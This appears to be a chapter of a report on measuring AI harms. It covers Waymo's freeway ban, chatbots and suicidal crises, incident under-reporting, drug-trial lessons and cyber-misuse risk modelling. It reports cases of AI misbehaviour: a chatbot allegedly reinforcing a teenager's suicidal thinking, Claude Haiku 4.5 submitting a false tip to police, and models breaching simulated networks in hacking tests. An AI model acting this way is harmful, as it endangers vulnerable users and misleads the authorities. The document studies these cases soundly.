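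Deaths are too rare to estimate the death rate precisely, even from this many miles. American roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect three or four in 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as the average car, there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing one death or none.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars kept running on city streets.

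The 82 per cent figure doesn't show that California was wrong. A car that drives into a closed construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count of injury crashes. Suppose Waymo's cars came across 200 closed construction zones and entered 10 of them. That 5 per cent failure rate would be alarming for road workers, but even if all 10 entries were counted, they would barely change an average over 270 million miles. The 2025 paper also left out freeways, so its results are weak evidence of how the cars perform there.

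Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one may exist in all of them. A single incident is therefore more informative about the fleet than one person's mistake is about other drivers, and one update may fix every car. In this case the incident record gave an early warning that the crash rate could not. Atherton's list for May to July includes Waymo cars entering closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California in April, seven months before the ban.

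However, if Waymo's cars proved as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are in cities, banning them there would lead to more injuries, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. The average is therefore relevant to how long a ban should last and how much it should cover. A ban limited to freeways, where the fault appeared, keeps most of the demonstrated benefit.

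### Chatbots and suicidal crises

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether chatbots make suicidal people worse. None of them measures the effect directly.

Lawsuits and case reports give the most detail. In one case from April 2026, the parents of a 15-year-old boy who died in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene, according to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) refers to a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI and a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. A settlement does not usually determine whether the chatbot caused the death.

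Chat logs can show exactly what a chatbot wrote and when, including whether it encouraged self-harm or directed the person to help, so they can expose a dangerous failure. But we can't learn from them whether the person would have died without the chatbot, or how often such conversations happen.

The number of ChatGPT users makes it hard to tell from lawsuits whether the chatbot raises or lowers the suicide rate. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If they died by suicide at the worldwide rate of about nine per 100,000 a year, there would be about 72,000 such deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of those people would have talked to it shortly before they died. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1 per cent, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, and a few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either.

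OpenAI has published some of the missing exposure figures. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate shows how many people in crisis may be talking to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT caused their crisis, since people who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help.

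The 0.15 per cent estimate is also sensitive to small errors. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15 per cent. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

OpenAI also reported that an updated version of its GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, and a poor reply does not necessarily hurt the reader, so multiplying the remaining 9 per cent by 1.2 million would not give the number of people harmed.

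Randomised studies are better at showing cause, but they measure milder outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but not show whether people would have been better off without it.

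*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) did include such a group. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. This is good evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can help. But staff monitored Therabot's conversations for safety, and the result offers little reassurance about a general chatbot that a teenager uses alone at night.

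Neither trial could measure an effect on suicide. At a suicide rate of nine per 100,000 a year, a trial would need to follow about 260,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. More practically, a company could randomly assign users in crisis to one of two versions of a safeguard and compare how many seek help. The company would need ethical oversight and users' consent to follow-up. The comparison would show which version works better, but not whether chatbots do more harm than good overall.

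The lawsuits already justify fixing the failures they document, because a developer doesn't need to know the population-wide death rate to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide. Withdrawing chatbots from everyone in distress is harder to justify, because it could also remove help from some of the 1.2 million.

### Harms that hardly ever become incidents

A harm usually enters a database only if it has a date, a victim who notices it, some sign that AI was involved, and a journalist or lawyer who takes an interest. Slow harms often have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The whole scandal has one incident number, though Paeth and colleagues note that nobody can say exactly when the algorithm's part began or when the harm to the families ended.

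Harms to workers are often spread thinly over many people. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both collections in August 2024 and identified 57 labour-related incidents among the 721 in the AI Incident Database. The database had no direct filter for incidents involving workers, so Ledford used keyword searches and sorted the results manually. The OECD's monitor listed 600 American incidents affecting workers since January 2023, but 35 per cent of them were future threats, compared with 25 per cent across the whole monitor. The American incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and Ledford notes that the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage regardless of how much AI had harmed workers in each industry.

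Only five of the 148 incidents that Atherton grouped for May to July 2026 concerned jobs, prices or profiling, but that doesn't mean such harms are rare. If AI leads a company to hire nine people instead of ten, the tenth applicant won't know why the job disappeared. A study that found this pattern across thousands of companies would normally enter the AI Incident Database as an "issue", not an incident, because it wouldn't identify a specific event. Employment records are a better place to look. Humlum and Vestergaard used them in Denmark and found little effect on pay or hours, so the small number of incidents doesn't prove a large hidden harm either.

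Other harms go unnoticed even when they happen on a specific date. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the problem, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic develops the model and studies its behaviour closely, so a business that uses AI agents without keeping detailed logs would probably miss more.

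Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from disclosing the harms they do find. Richards and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database has recorded formal responses to only 5.8 per cent of new incidents since it began tracking responses in 2023. Voluntary reporting has also performed poorly in healthcare, where CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that it missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

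Mandatory reporting would help, but McGregor notes that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require it only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. Companies also can't report harms they have missed, and a count of reports still needs a denominator. Regulators could ask for one at the same time, for example by requiring an AI hiring company to state how many applicants its software rejected as well as how many complained.

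Under-reporting could easily change the decision about Model X. About 38 extra break-ins a year would cancel the benefits that remain after the deductions for checking, bottlenecks and rival tools. If investigators traced one in 20 of those break-ins to an AI system and a journalist wrote about each traced case, the databases would gain about two entries a year.

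## What medicine has learned from the same mismatch

Medicine has faced a similar split in its evidence for decades. Drug companies show a medicine's benefits mostly in randomised trials, while many of its harms are discovered only after it goes on sale, through doctors' reports and patients' records. Researchers have checked how often each kind of study is wrong about harms, and the results don't support the common assumption that weaker studies exaggerate them.

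### Trials designed to find benefits

In *Hollow Hunt for Harms* (2016), the philosopher of science Stegenga argues that drug trials have high power to detect benefits and low power to detect harms. He blames ordinary design choices, starting with trial size. Because each extra patient costs money, a company recruits only enough to detect the benefit it hopes for.

Suppose 500 people take a new drug and 500 take a placebo. If the drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 50 per cent, the trial has about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug also raises the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the trial has about a one in four chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 2,300 people in each group. If a million people then take the drug, it will cause 10,000 cases of a harm that the trial probably missed.

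Stegenga cites a 2009 study by Tsang, Colley and Lynd, who looked at trials that reported no statistically significant serious harms. They calculated that the trials' power to detect such harms was between 7 and 37 per cent.

Researchers also choose patients in ways that hide harms. They often exclude people who are old, pregnant, ill with something else or taking other drugs, because a more uniform group makes a benefit easier to detect. The excluded people are often the ones a new drug is most likely to hurt, and doctors will later prescribe it to many of them. One large trial, ASSENT-2, excluded anyone with another disorder that the investigator thought would put them at greater risk. This protected those patients, but it also meant the trial couldn't measure what would happen to similar patients treated outside it.

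Trials can miss other harms because they appear too late or because the measurements don't capture them. It took three years of treatment for researchers to find that Ritalin could stunt children's growth. Many antidepressant trials used a depression scale on which both occasional and severe suicidal thoughts can score three out of four, so a patient's suicidal thoughts could get much worse without the score changing.

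Trials of AI tools have the same imbalance. If Model X leaks confidential data once in a million uses, a productivity trial covering 60,000 uses has only about a 6 per cent chance of including a leak.

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected harms. Stegenga cites a survey that found this reporting misses 94 per cent of them. At that rate, 60 reports would represent 1,000 cases.

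### Rosiglitazone

Stegenga's main example is rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, once the world's best-selling drug for type 2 diabetes. SmithKline Beecham launched it in 1999 and became part of GlaxoSmithKline the following year. Most of the drug's trials were too small or too short to reveal much about heart disease. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a set of 54 trials, of which 15 recorded no major cardiovascular events in any group and another 21 recorded them in only one group.

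In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials, only seven of them published, and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher with rosiglitazone. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this family of drugs, gives the confidence interval as 3 to 98 per cent. According to NEJM Clinician, about 0.6 per cent of patients in these trials had heart attacks, so a 43 per cent increase would mean roughly two extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients. According to Stegenga, the drug's manufacturer and the FDA, the American drug regulator, had already found similar results in their own analyses but had not published them.

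A much larger trial, RECORD, was already under way. Stegenga presents it as the company's attempt to disprove the danger, though *Thiazolidinediones* states that the European regulator had asked for it in 2000. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009) report in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* that they followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. The patients took either rosiglitazone with one standard diabetes drug or a combination of two standard drugs.

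The main outcome was any hospital stay or death from cardiovascular causes. Stegenga objects that this measure included many hospital stays unrelated to the drug, which diluted any difference between the groups. Suppose a drug raises the number of heart attacks from 60 to 86 among 2,200 patients, an increase of 43 per cent that would be statistically significant. If each group also has 260 unrelated hospital stays, the totals become 320 and 346, an increase of only 8 per cent, which chance could easily produce.

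In the RECORD trial, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group were hospitalized or died from cardiovascular causes. The totals were nearly equal, but heart failure hospitalized or killed 61 patients on rosiglitazone, compared with 29 in the other group. An AI company could hide a problem in the same way if it published only the total number of complaints about its chatbot, because complaints about encouragement to self-harm could double and the total might barely change.

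A broad measure is useful because patients want to know whether a drug makes them more likely to end up in hospital for any cardiovascular reason. Home and colleagues found no overall increase, and they reported the heart failure result separately. But the total can't show whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks, and RECORD's separate count of heart attacks couldn't either. Heart attacks were 14 per cent more common with rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval from 20 per cent fewer to 63 per cent more, so the data fitted both no effect and the 43 per cent increase reported in 2007. The choice of patients made the estimate less precise, because they had about 40 per cent fewer heart attacks than similar people with diabetes outside the trial.

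In 2013 the FDA decided to lift restrictions on the drug. It said RECORD's data "do not confirm the signal of increased risk of heart attacks", as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). Stegenga's article, published three years later, does not mention this decision and treats the heart attacks as an established harm.

*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), the most thorough later analysis, supports part of each view. It used the records of 21,156 patients from 33 trials. The odds of heart failure were 54 per cent higher with rosiglitazone, which is clear evidence of harm. The odds of a heart attack were 17 per cent higher, but the interval ran from 8 per cent lower to 51 per cent higher. In 26 of the 29 trials where the researchers could compare the two sources, the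 patients' records showed more heart attacks than the company's summaries. Stegenga was therefore right that published data can leave out harms, but the evidence that this drug causes heart attacks is still uncertain.

Howick, reviewing Stegenga's 2018 book *Medical Nihilism*, agrees with much of its criticism but thinks Stegenga gives up on the methods too easily. He points out that researchers exposed rosiglitazone's harms by systematically combining trials, so the usual methods can work when people use them properly. This is a good reply, and the 2016 article itself accepts that larger and longer trials could find harms reliably. But Nissen and Wolski's result came eight years after the drug went on sale, and they could find the unpublished trials only because a lawsuit over a different drug had led the company to set up a public registry.

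The same approach could strengthen the evidence on AI. Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling in novices' success, but four or five trials of that size, using the same tasks and similar models, could together detect a doubling fairly reliably. Researchers would have to agree on the tasks in advance and publish every result.

### Whether weaker studies exaggerate harm

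People often distrust reports of harm from studies without randomisation, because patients who get a drug may have been sicker to begin with. If that were the main source of error, such studies would usually find more harm than randomised trials do. Papanikolaou, Christidi and Ioannidis tested this in 2006 by comparing the two kinds of study on the same harms. Of 66 candidate harms, they found 15 that both large randomised trials and non-randomised studies of at least 4,000 people had measured.

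The data allowed a comparison of relative risks for 13 harms. A relative risk of 1.5 means that the treatment raises the risk by 50 per cent. For seven of the 13, one kind of study found an increase more than twice as large as the other did, but neither kind consistently found the larger increase. Absolute risks, meaning the number of extra people harmed, could be compared for eight harms, and the randomised trials found the larger excess in six of them.

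The likely explanation is that trial staff record patients' problems more carefully than busy doctors do. Suppose a drug raises the true rate of a harm from 10 to 20 per 1,000 patients. A trial that records every case would find a relative risk of two and an excess of 10 per 1,000. Hospital records that miss nine cases in ten would show rates of 1 and 2 per 1,000. The relative risk would still be two, but the excess would be only 1 per 1,000. Incomplete records can therefore leave out most of the people harmed, even when the comparison between the groups is fair.

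Studies of unexpected harms also avoid one common bias. Doctors choose who gets a drug partly by who they think will benefit, but they can't take into account a side effect that nobody knows about yet.

Six out of eight is weak evidence of a general pattern, because a fair coin lands heads at least six times in eight tosses about one time in seven. Chance could easily explain all but one of the eight differences. The exception was convulsions after whooping cough vaccination, where the trials found an excess almost 40 times as large as the non-randomised studies did. For relative risk, chance could not easily explain two of the differences, and in both the non-randomised studies found more harm. Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, later made a larger comparison and found no difference on average.

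Weaker evidence can still exaggerate particular harms, as happened with statins, which lower cholesterol. Their labels list dozens of possible side effects, based mainly on studies that were not randomised or in which patients knew what they were taking. Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, checked 66 of these against 19 trials with 123,940 participants, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the statin. The trials supported only four, including abnormal liver tests and swelling, and did not support memory problems, depression or poor sleep. The 66 excluded muscle effects and a slight increase in diabetes, which earlier research had already established.

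Memory problems and poor sleep are common among people in their sixties, and a patient who has read the label on a statin may blame the drug. Reith and colleagues estimate that five years of effective treatment prevents heart attacks, strokes and similar events in about 1,000 of every 10,000 people who already have vascular disease. Patients who stop taking statins because of a problem the drug didn't cause lose that protection, and some could die as a result.

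So a study's design does not by itself show whether it overstates or understates harm. That depends more on how people notice the harm and what they blame for it. An AI incident database could include too many layoffs, because a company can easily blame AI for them, and too few break-ins, because a skilled attacker leaves little trace.

### The rule of three

When a study finds no cases of a harm, statisticians use the "rule of three". If the harm has not occurred in n independent uses, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n.

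For example, suppose 3,000 people use Model X for a month and none of them suffers a serious harm. The limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance that all 3,000 people avoided harm would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This result is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million users would suffer 1,000 serious harms a month.

The rule gives an upper limit rather than a best guess, since the true rate could be zero. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million uses with no harm. The rule also assumes that someone would notice every case. If the company detects only half, the limit for 3,000 users doubles to about 1 in 500. The rule further assumes that later users resemble the first 3,000, which is unlikely if those were the company's own staff.

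### How drug regulators put both sides on one page

Regulators rarely reduce a drug's benefits and harms to a single number. The FDA writes an assessment with four parts: the disease and how serious it is, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefits, and its risks and any plan for managing them. For each part, officials set out the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They then judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. The European Medicines Agency also uses an effects table listing the main good and bad effects, the results for each group, and the strength of the evidence.

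This format makes it harder to leave something out. If a company has measured a benefit but has only case reports for a harm, the harm still gets its own row, with a note on how weak the evidence is. The section on existing treatments covers what patients would do without the drug, so it serves a similar purpose to marginal risk and the counterfactual. The plan for managing risks lets officials consider options between approval and a ban, such as limiting who may prescribe the drug.

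The structure does not settle disagreements about values or uncertainty. In September 2010 the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending rosiglitazone, which took it off the European market. Its expert committee believed that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks, according to Belgium's regulator, AFMPS (2010). The FDA instead kept the drug available with restrictions, and by December 2015 it had removed the last of the special safety requirements after finding no important new safety information (FDA, 2015). A written assessment at least lets outsiders see whether two regulators disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

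### An AI trial that measured both sides

Some AI products fit this format well. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of checking breast scans. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI estimated how likely each scan was to show cancer, and that estimate determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

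The researchers measured benefits and harms in the same women. A missed cancer or a false alarm is a harm, and both have a known denominator. The trial also tracked interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, often because the first screening missed them. In an effects table, the main results look like this:

| Effect | With AI | Without AI | Strength of the evidence |
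|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Statistically significant |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | No sign of a difference, and the estimates are precise |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 12% fewer, with an interval from 35% fewer to 18% more |

AI helped radiologists find more cancers without causing more false alarms, and reduced their reading workload. The fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was not statistically significant. But the researchers had decided in advance to use a non-inferiority test, which required ruling out an increase in these cancers of more than 20 per cent. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18 per cent increase, so the trial narrowly passed. This test is a better way to check for harm than looking for a significant difference, because a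 small, imprecise trial would fail it instead of appearing to show that the product is safe.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, which showed that the AI group's detection rate had not fallen. The full trial is strong evidence that this system is at least a reasonable substitute for a second radiologist on many scans. It does not show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, since some of the extra cancers detected might never have become dangerous.

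### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A general-purpose model such as Model X differs from a drug or a mammography tool in ways that an effects table cannot fix, and one of these is deliberate misuse. Heart failure was an unintended effect of rosiglitazone, but a criminal who uses Model X to break into networks intends to cause harm. If the company blocks one method, the criminal may look for another, so last year's rate of harm may not predict next year's. The rule of three is little help, because finding no harm among 3,000 office workers provides almost no evidence about a gang that has not yet started using the model. Drug regulators do consider misuse of opioids and other addictive medicines, but the main victim is usually the person who misuses the drug.

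Many victims of AI misuse don't use the AI themselves. In the Swedish trial, the AI might give a woman a false alarm, but it might also find her cancer, so she could weigh the risk against the benefit. If someone uses Model X to attack a company's network, the company may gain nothing from the model and may never have agreed to the risk. Such harms are also hard to detect in a trial. If researchers randomly gave 1,000 people access to Model X and compared them with 1,000 people without it, the victims of any attack would probably be in neither group. Antibiotics raise a similar problem, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, but most drugs mainly affect the people who take them.

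A drug also has a defined dose and purpose. The rosiglitazone trials tested doses of 4 or 8 milligrams in people with diabetes. By contrast, one person might use Model X to check a recipe once a month, while another runs it for 15 hours at a time to search for security flaws. The average benefit or harm across all these uses will change whenever the mix of uses does. A developer could improve on a single average by separately assessing each major use, such as customer support or medical advice, but users will keep finding uses that nobody assessed.

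Finally, AI products change faster than researchers can finish long trials. Rosiglitazone was the same drug at the end of RECORD as at the beginning. But the Swedish researchers recruited women in 2021 and 2022 and published the interval cancer results in 2026, and by then the software had a newer version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with the newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers.

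Re-scoring old scans is a quick way to check whether an update has made a tool worse, though it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Developers of general-purpose models can rerun old tests too, but an update may add a dangerous ability that those tests don't cover. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network, and a few months later its successor broke in on every completed run. Even a five-year trial of the older model would not have measured the harm the newer one could do.

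## Turning test results into expected harm

A risk model estimates how much harm a dangerous ability would cause in a year. It combines a test result with numbers that the test can't provide, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage each success would do. Those numbers are often guesses, and they can affect the estimate more than the test result does.

### Attempts, success and damage

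AI companies define dangerous hacking abilities in ways that are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, OpenAI's refers to what a model can do, and Anthropic dropped the category from its safety policy in February 2026. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose translating them all into one quantity:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

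They calculate this for each kind of attack, with AI and without it, and add up the differences.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on mid-sized companies. If 2 per cent succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. With Model X, the criminals make 1,500 attempts and 3 per cent succeed, which raises the expected harm to $225 million. The added harm is $125 million. If limiting Model X to vetted users cuts the added harm by four-fifths, $25 million of it remains.

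The table changes one input at a time, before any limit on access.

| Input | Central value | Range tried | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with AI | 1,500 | 1,000 to 3,000 | $50m to $350m |
| Chance of success with AI | 3% | 2% to 10% | $50m to $650m |
| Harm per success, with or without AI | $5m | $1m to $10m | $25m to $250m |

The chance of success matters most here. Varying it fivefold changes the added harm thirteenfold, because a higher success rate raises the total with AI but not the $100 million baseline. Harm per success has a wider, tenfold range, but it scales both totals equally, so the added harm varies only tenfold.

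The limit on access matters just as much. If it halved the added harm, $62.5 million would remain, and if it cut the harm by 95 per cent, about $6 million would remain. The limit would also exclude many of the 100,000 office workers, so the developer can't weigh the $25 million against the benefits of general access.

Anterola and colleagues' general formula for release conditions is misleading here because it multiplies the total expected harm with AI by a release factor, which is 1 for a public API. In the example, a factor of 0.2 would reduce $225 million to $45 million, which is less harm than the criminals caused without AI. The paper's appendix avoids this by scaling only the added harm.

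But the appendix's method is also incomplete, because it counts only the harm from the extra attempts. In the example, those are 500 attempts at a 3 per cent success rate, which add $75 million of harm. The method leaves out the other $50 million of added harm, which comes from the original 1,000 attempts succeeding more often.

### A cyber calculation for five kinds of access

For their cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues started from $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For password phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, or $80 billion in total. They then assumed that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 20 per cent more attempts and that 12 per cent of the extra attempts would succeed, which adds $19.2 billion a year. Across all ten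 kinds of attack, they estimated that a public API would add $67.9 billion a year.

| Form of access | Added harm per year | If the baseline is $100bn or $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8bn | $27.2bn or $271.6bn |
| Public API | $67.9bn | $13.6bn or $135.8bn |
| API with safety filters | $39.3bn | $7.9bn or $78.7bn |
| API for vetted users | $0.32bn | $0.06bn or $0.63bn |
| Developer's staff only | Under $0.01bn | Under $0.01bn |

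Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. The figures for the first three forms of access exceed it, and those for the last two don't. The comparison is loose because the law's figure refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small frauds.

They make a strong claim only about the public API, whose expected harm stays above $1 billion across the range of baselines. They think limiting access to vetted users could be enough, but only if audits showed that the safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of a public API's. No audit has shown this for any existing scheme. They consider only internal use clearly acceptable.

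The paper proposes a trigger for stronger safeguards that is simpler than these totals. A model reaches it by completing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, within a fixed computing limit. The paper doesn't offer the totals as a rule for release, and Anterola and colleagues say the trigger would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed.

### Measured inputs and assumptions

The only inputs that rest on outside data are the $500 billion baseline and Mythos Preview's record on The Last Ones, which it completed in six of ten attempts. The researchers chose the rest themselves, including the division into ten kinds of attack, the number of extra attempts, the success rates for phishing and fraud, and the release factors, which they call "uncited author priors". For example, open weights count twice as much as a public API because the researchers judged doubling reasonable.

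The test result has little effect on the estimated total harm. It determines the success rate for only two of the ten kinds of attack, which together contribute $18 billion. The total would have been about $49.9 billion if Mythos Preview had failed every attempt and $79.9 billion if it had succeeded every time. The newer models that beat the harder Zero Energy network could therefore raise the estimate by only about $12 billion, however dangerous they are.

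Even that part is shaky, because the calculation uses the success rate on a simulated network as the success rate of AI-assisted attacks on real companies. When the researchers multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using mostly expert estimates for ransomware, they got 8.4 per cent rather than 60. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

The $67.9 billion is also measured against a world without AI, so it isn't a marginal risk. By the paper's figures, a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion. If such a model were already public, Mythos Preview would add only another $12 billion. That difference depends entirely on Mythos Preview succeeding in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Two equally good models would show a gap that large by chance about one time in six.

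The estimate rises if it also counts AI's effect on attempts that would have happened anyway. If AI raised their success rates to the levels the paper assumes for the extra attempts in its three lower tiers of attacker, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The same assumptions give $12 billion, $68 billion or $164 billion, depending on what the model replaces and whom it helps.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

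*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research institute GovAI, reviews 27 estimates before making its own. Some of the largest don't measure actual losses. One of RAND's models from 2018 produced a total of $10.1 trillion, but it left out the probability of an attack and included assets that no hacker could damage, such as cornfields.

The GovAI estimate has three parts. The first, about $200 billion, covers businesses and public bodies. In a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43 per cent reported a breach or attack in the past year, and 16 per cent of those suffered a harmful outcome. Each affected business's worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 per business across all those surveyed.

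Lukosiute and colleagues then multiplied by 3 to allow for each business's other incidents, by 1.4 million for the number of businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from Britain's economy to the world's. The product is a little under $180 billion, which they rounded up to $200 billion.

The multiplier of 3 is a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Businesses that reported attacks averaged about 20 a year. If only the worst attack cost anything, the total for businesses would fall to about $60 billion, and if all 20 were equally costly, it would rise to about $1.2 trillion. The researchers expect the true figure to be nearer the low end, because one bad incident often accounts for most of a year's losses.

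The second part, another $200 billion, is an estimate of what individuals lose, scaled up from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The third is $100 billion of spending on defence. Companies spend about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, and the researchers assumed that half of it pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the first part already covers. They left out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because these are harder to measure. Their 90 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

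The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of the GovAI estimate. The two figures are compatible because the FBI hears mostly from Americans, counts mainly the money that criminals took, and misses victims who never complain. If losses in other countries are proportional to the size of their economies, the worldwide total is $631 billion when one victim in ten reports and about $70 billion when nine in ten do. This check can rule out tens of trillions, but it is too rough to distinguish $100 billion from $500 billion.

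Reported losses rose to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and some of the scams would have happened without it, so the $893 million in the title doesn't measure the losses AI added. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to show directly an increase caused by AI. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues predict is 14 per cent of the baseline, about half the percentage rise the FBI recorded in a single year, so harm on that scale could occur without anyone being able to attribute it to AI.

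### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Researchers can ask experts to estimate an input that nobody has measured. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to provide estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies.

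The questions linked an AI's test score to real attacks. An expert might estimate how many criminals would attempt ransomware, or how often they would get into a network, if an AI could solve a particular hacking exercise. For each question, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this order is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then answered again.

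The researchers combined the experts' answers by simulation. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about chances of success, partly because a chance can't exceed 100 per cent. Disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

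In the combined results, a few very large values pulled the average total above the range containing the middle half of the simulations. In the worked example, one expert can raise the average in the same way. If eight experts expect 1,500 attempts and the ninth expects 15,000, the average is 3,000, and the added harm rises from $125 million to $350 million.

Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used only the AI's estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

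Later events haven't settled who was right. The questions were based on two sets of exercises, and the best model in the study had solved 55 per cent of one of them, Cybench. By July 2026 the top Cybench score was about 93 per cent, according to Anterola and colleagues. The conditions that the experts tried to imagine therefore partly exist now, but the loss data aren't good enough to show whether ransomware has increased as they predicted.

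### Why biology has no threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological attacks but stopped before producing a number. People can observe attempts, successes and losses in cybercrime, if only roughly, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era. Nobody has observed how often one would succeed, and the number of deaths is hypothetical.

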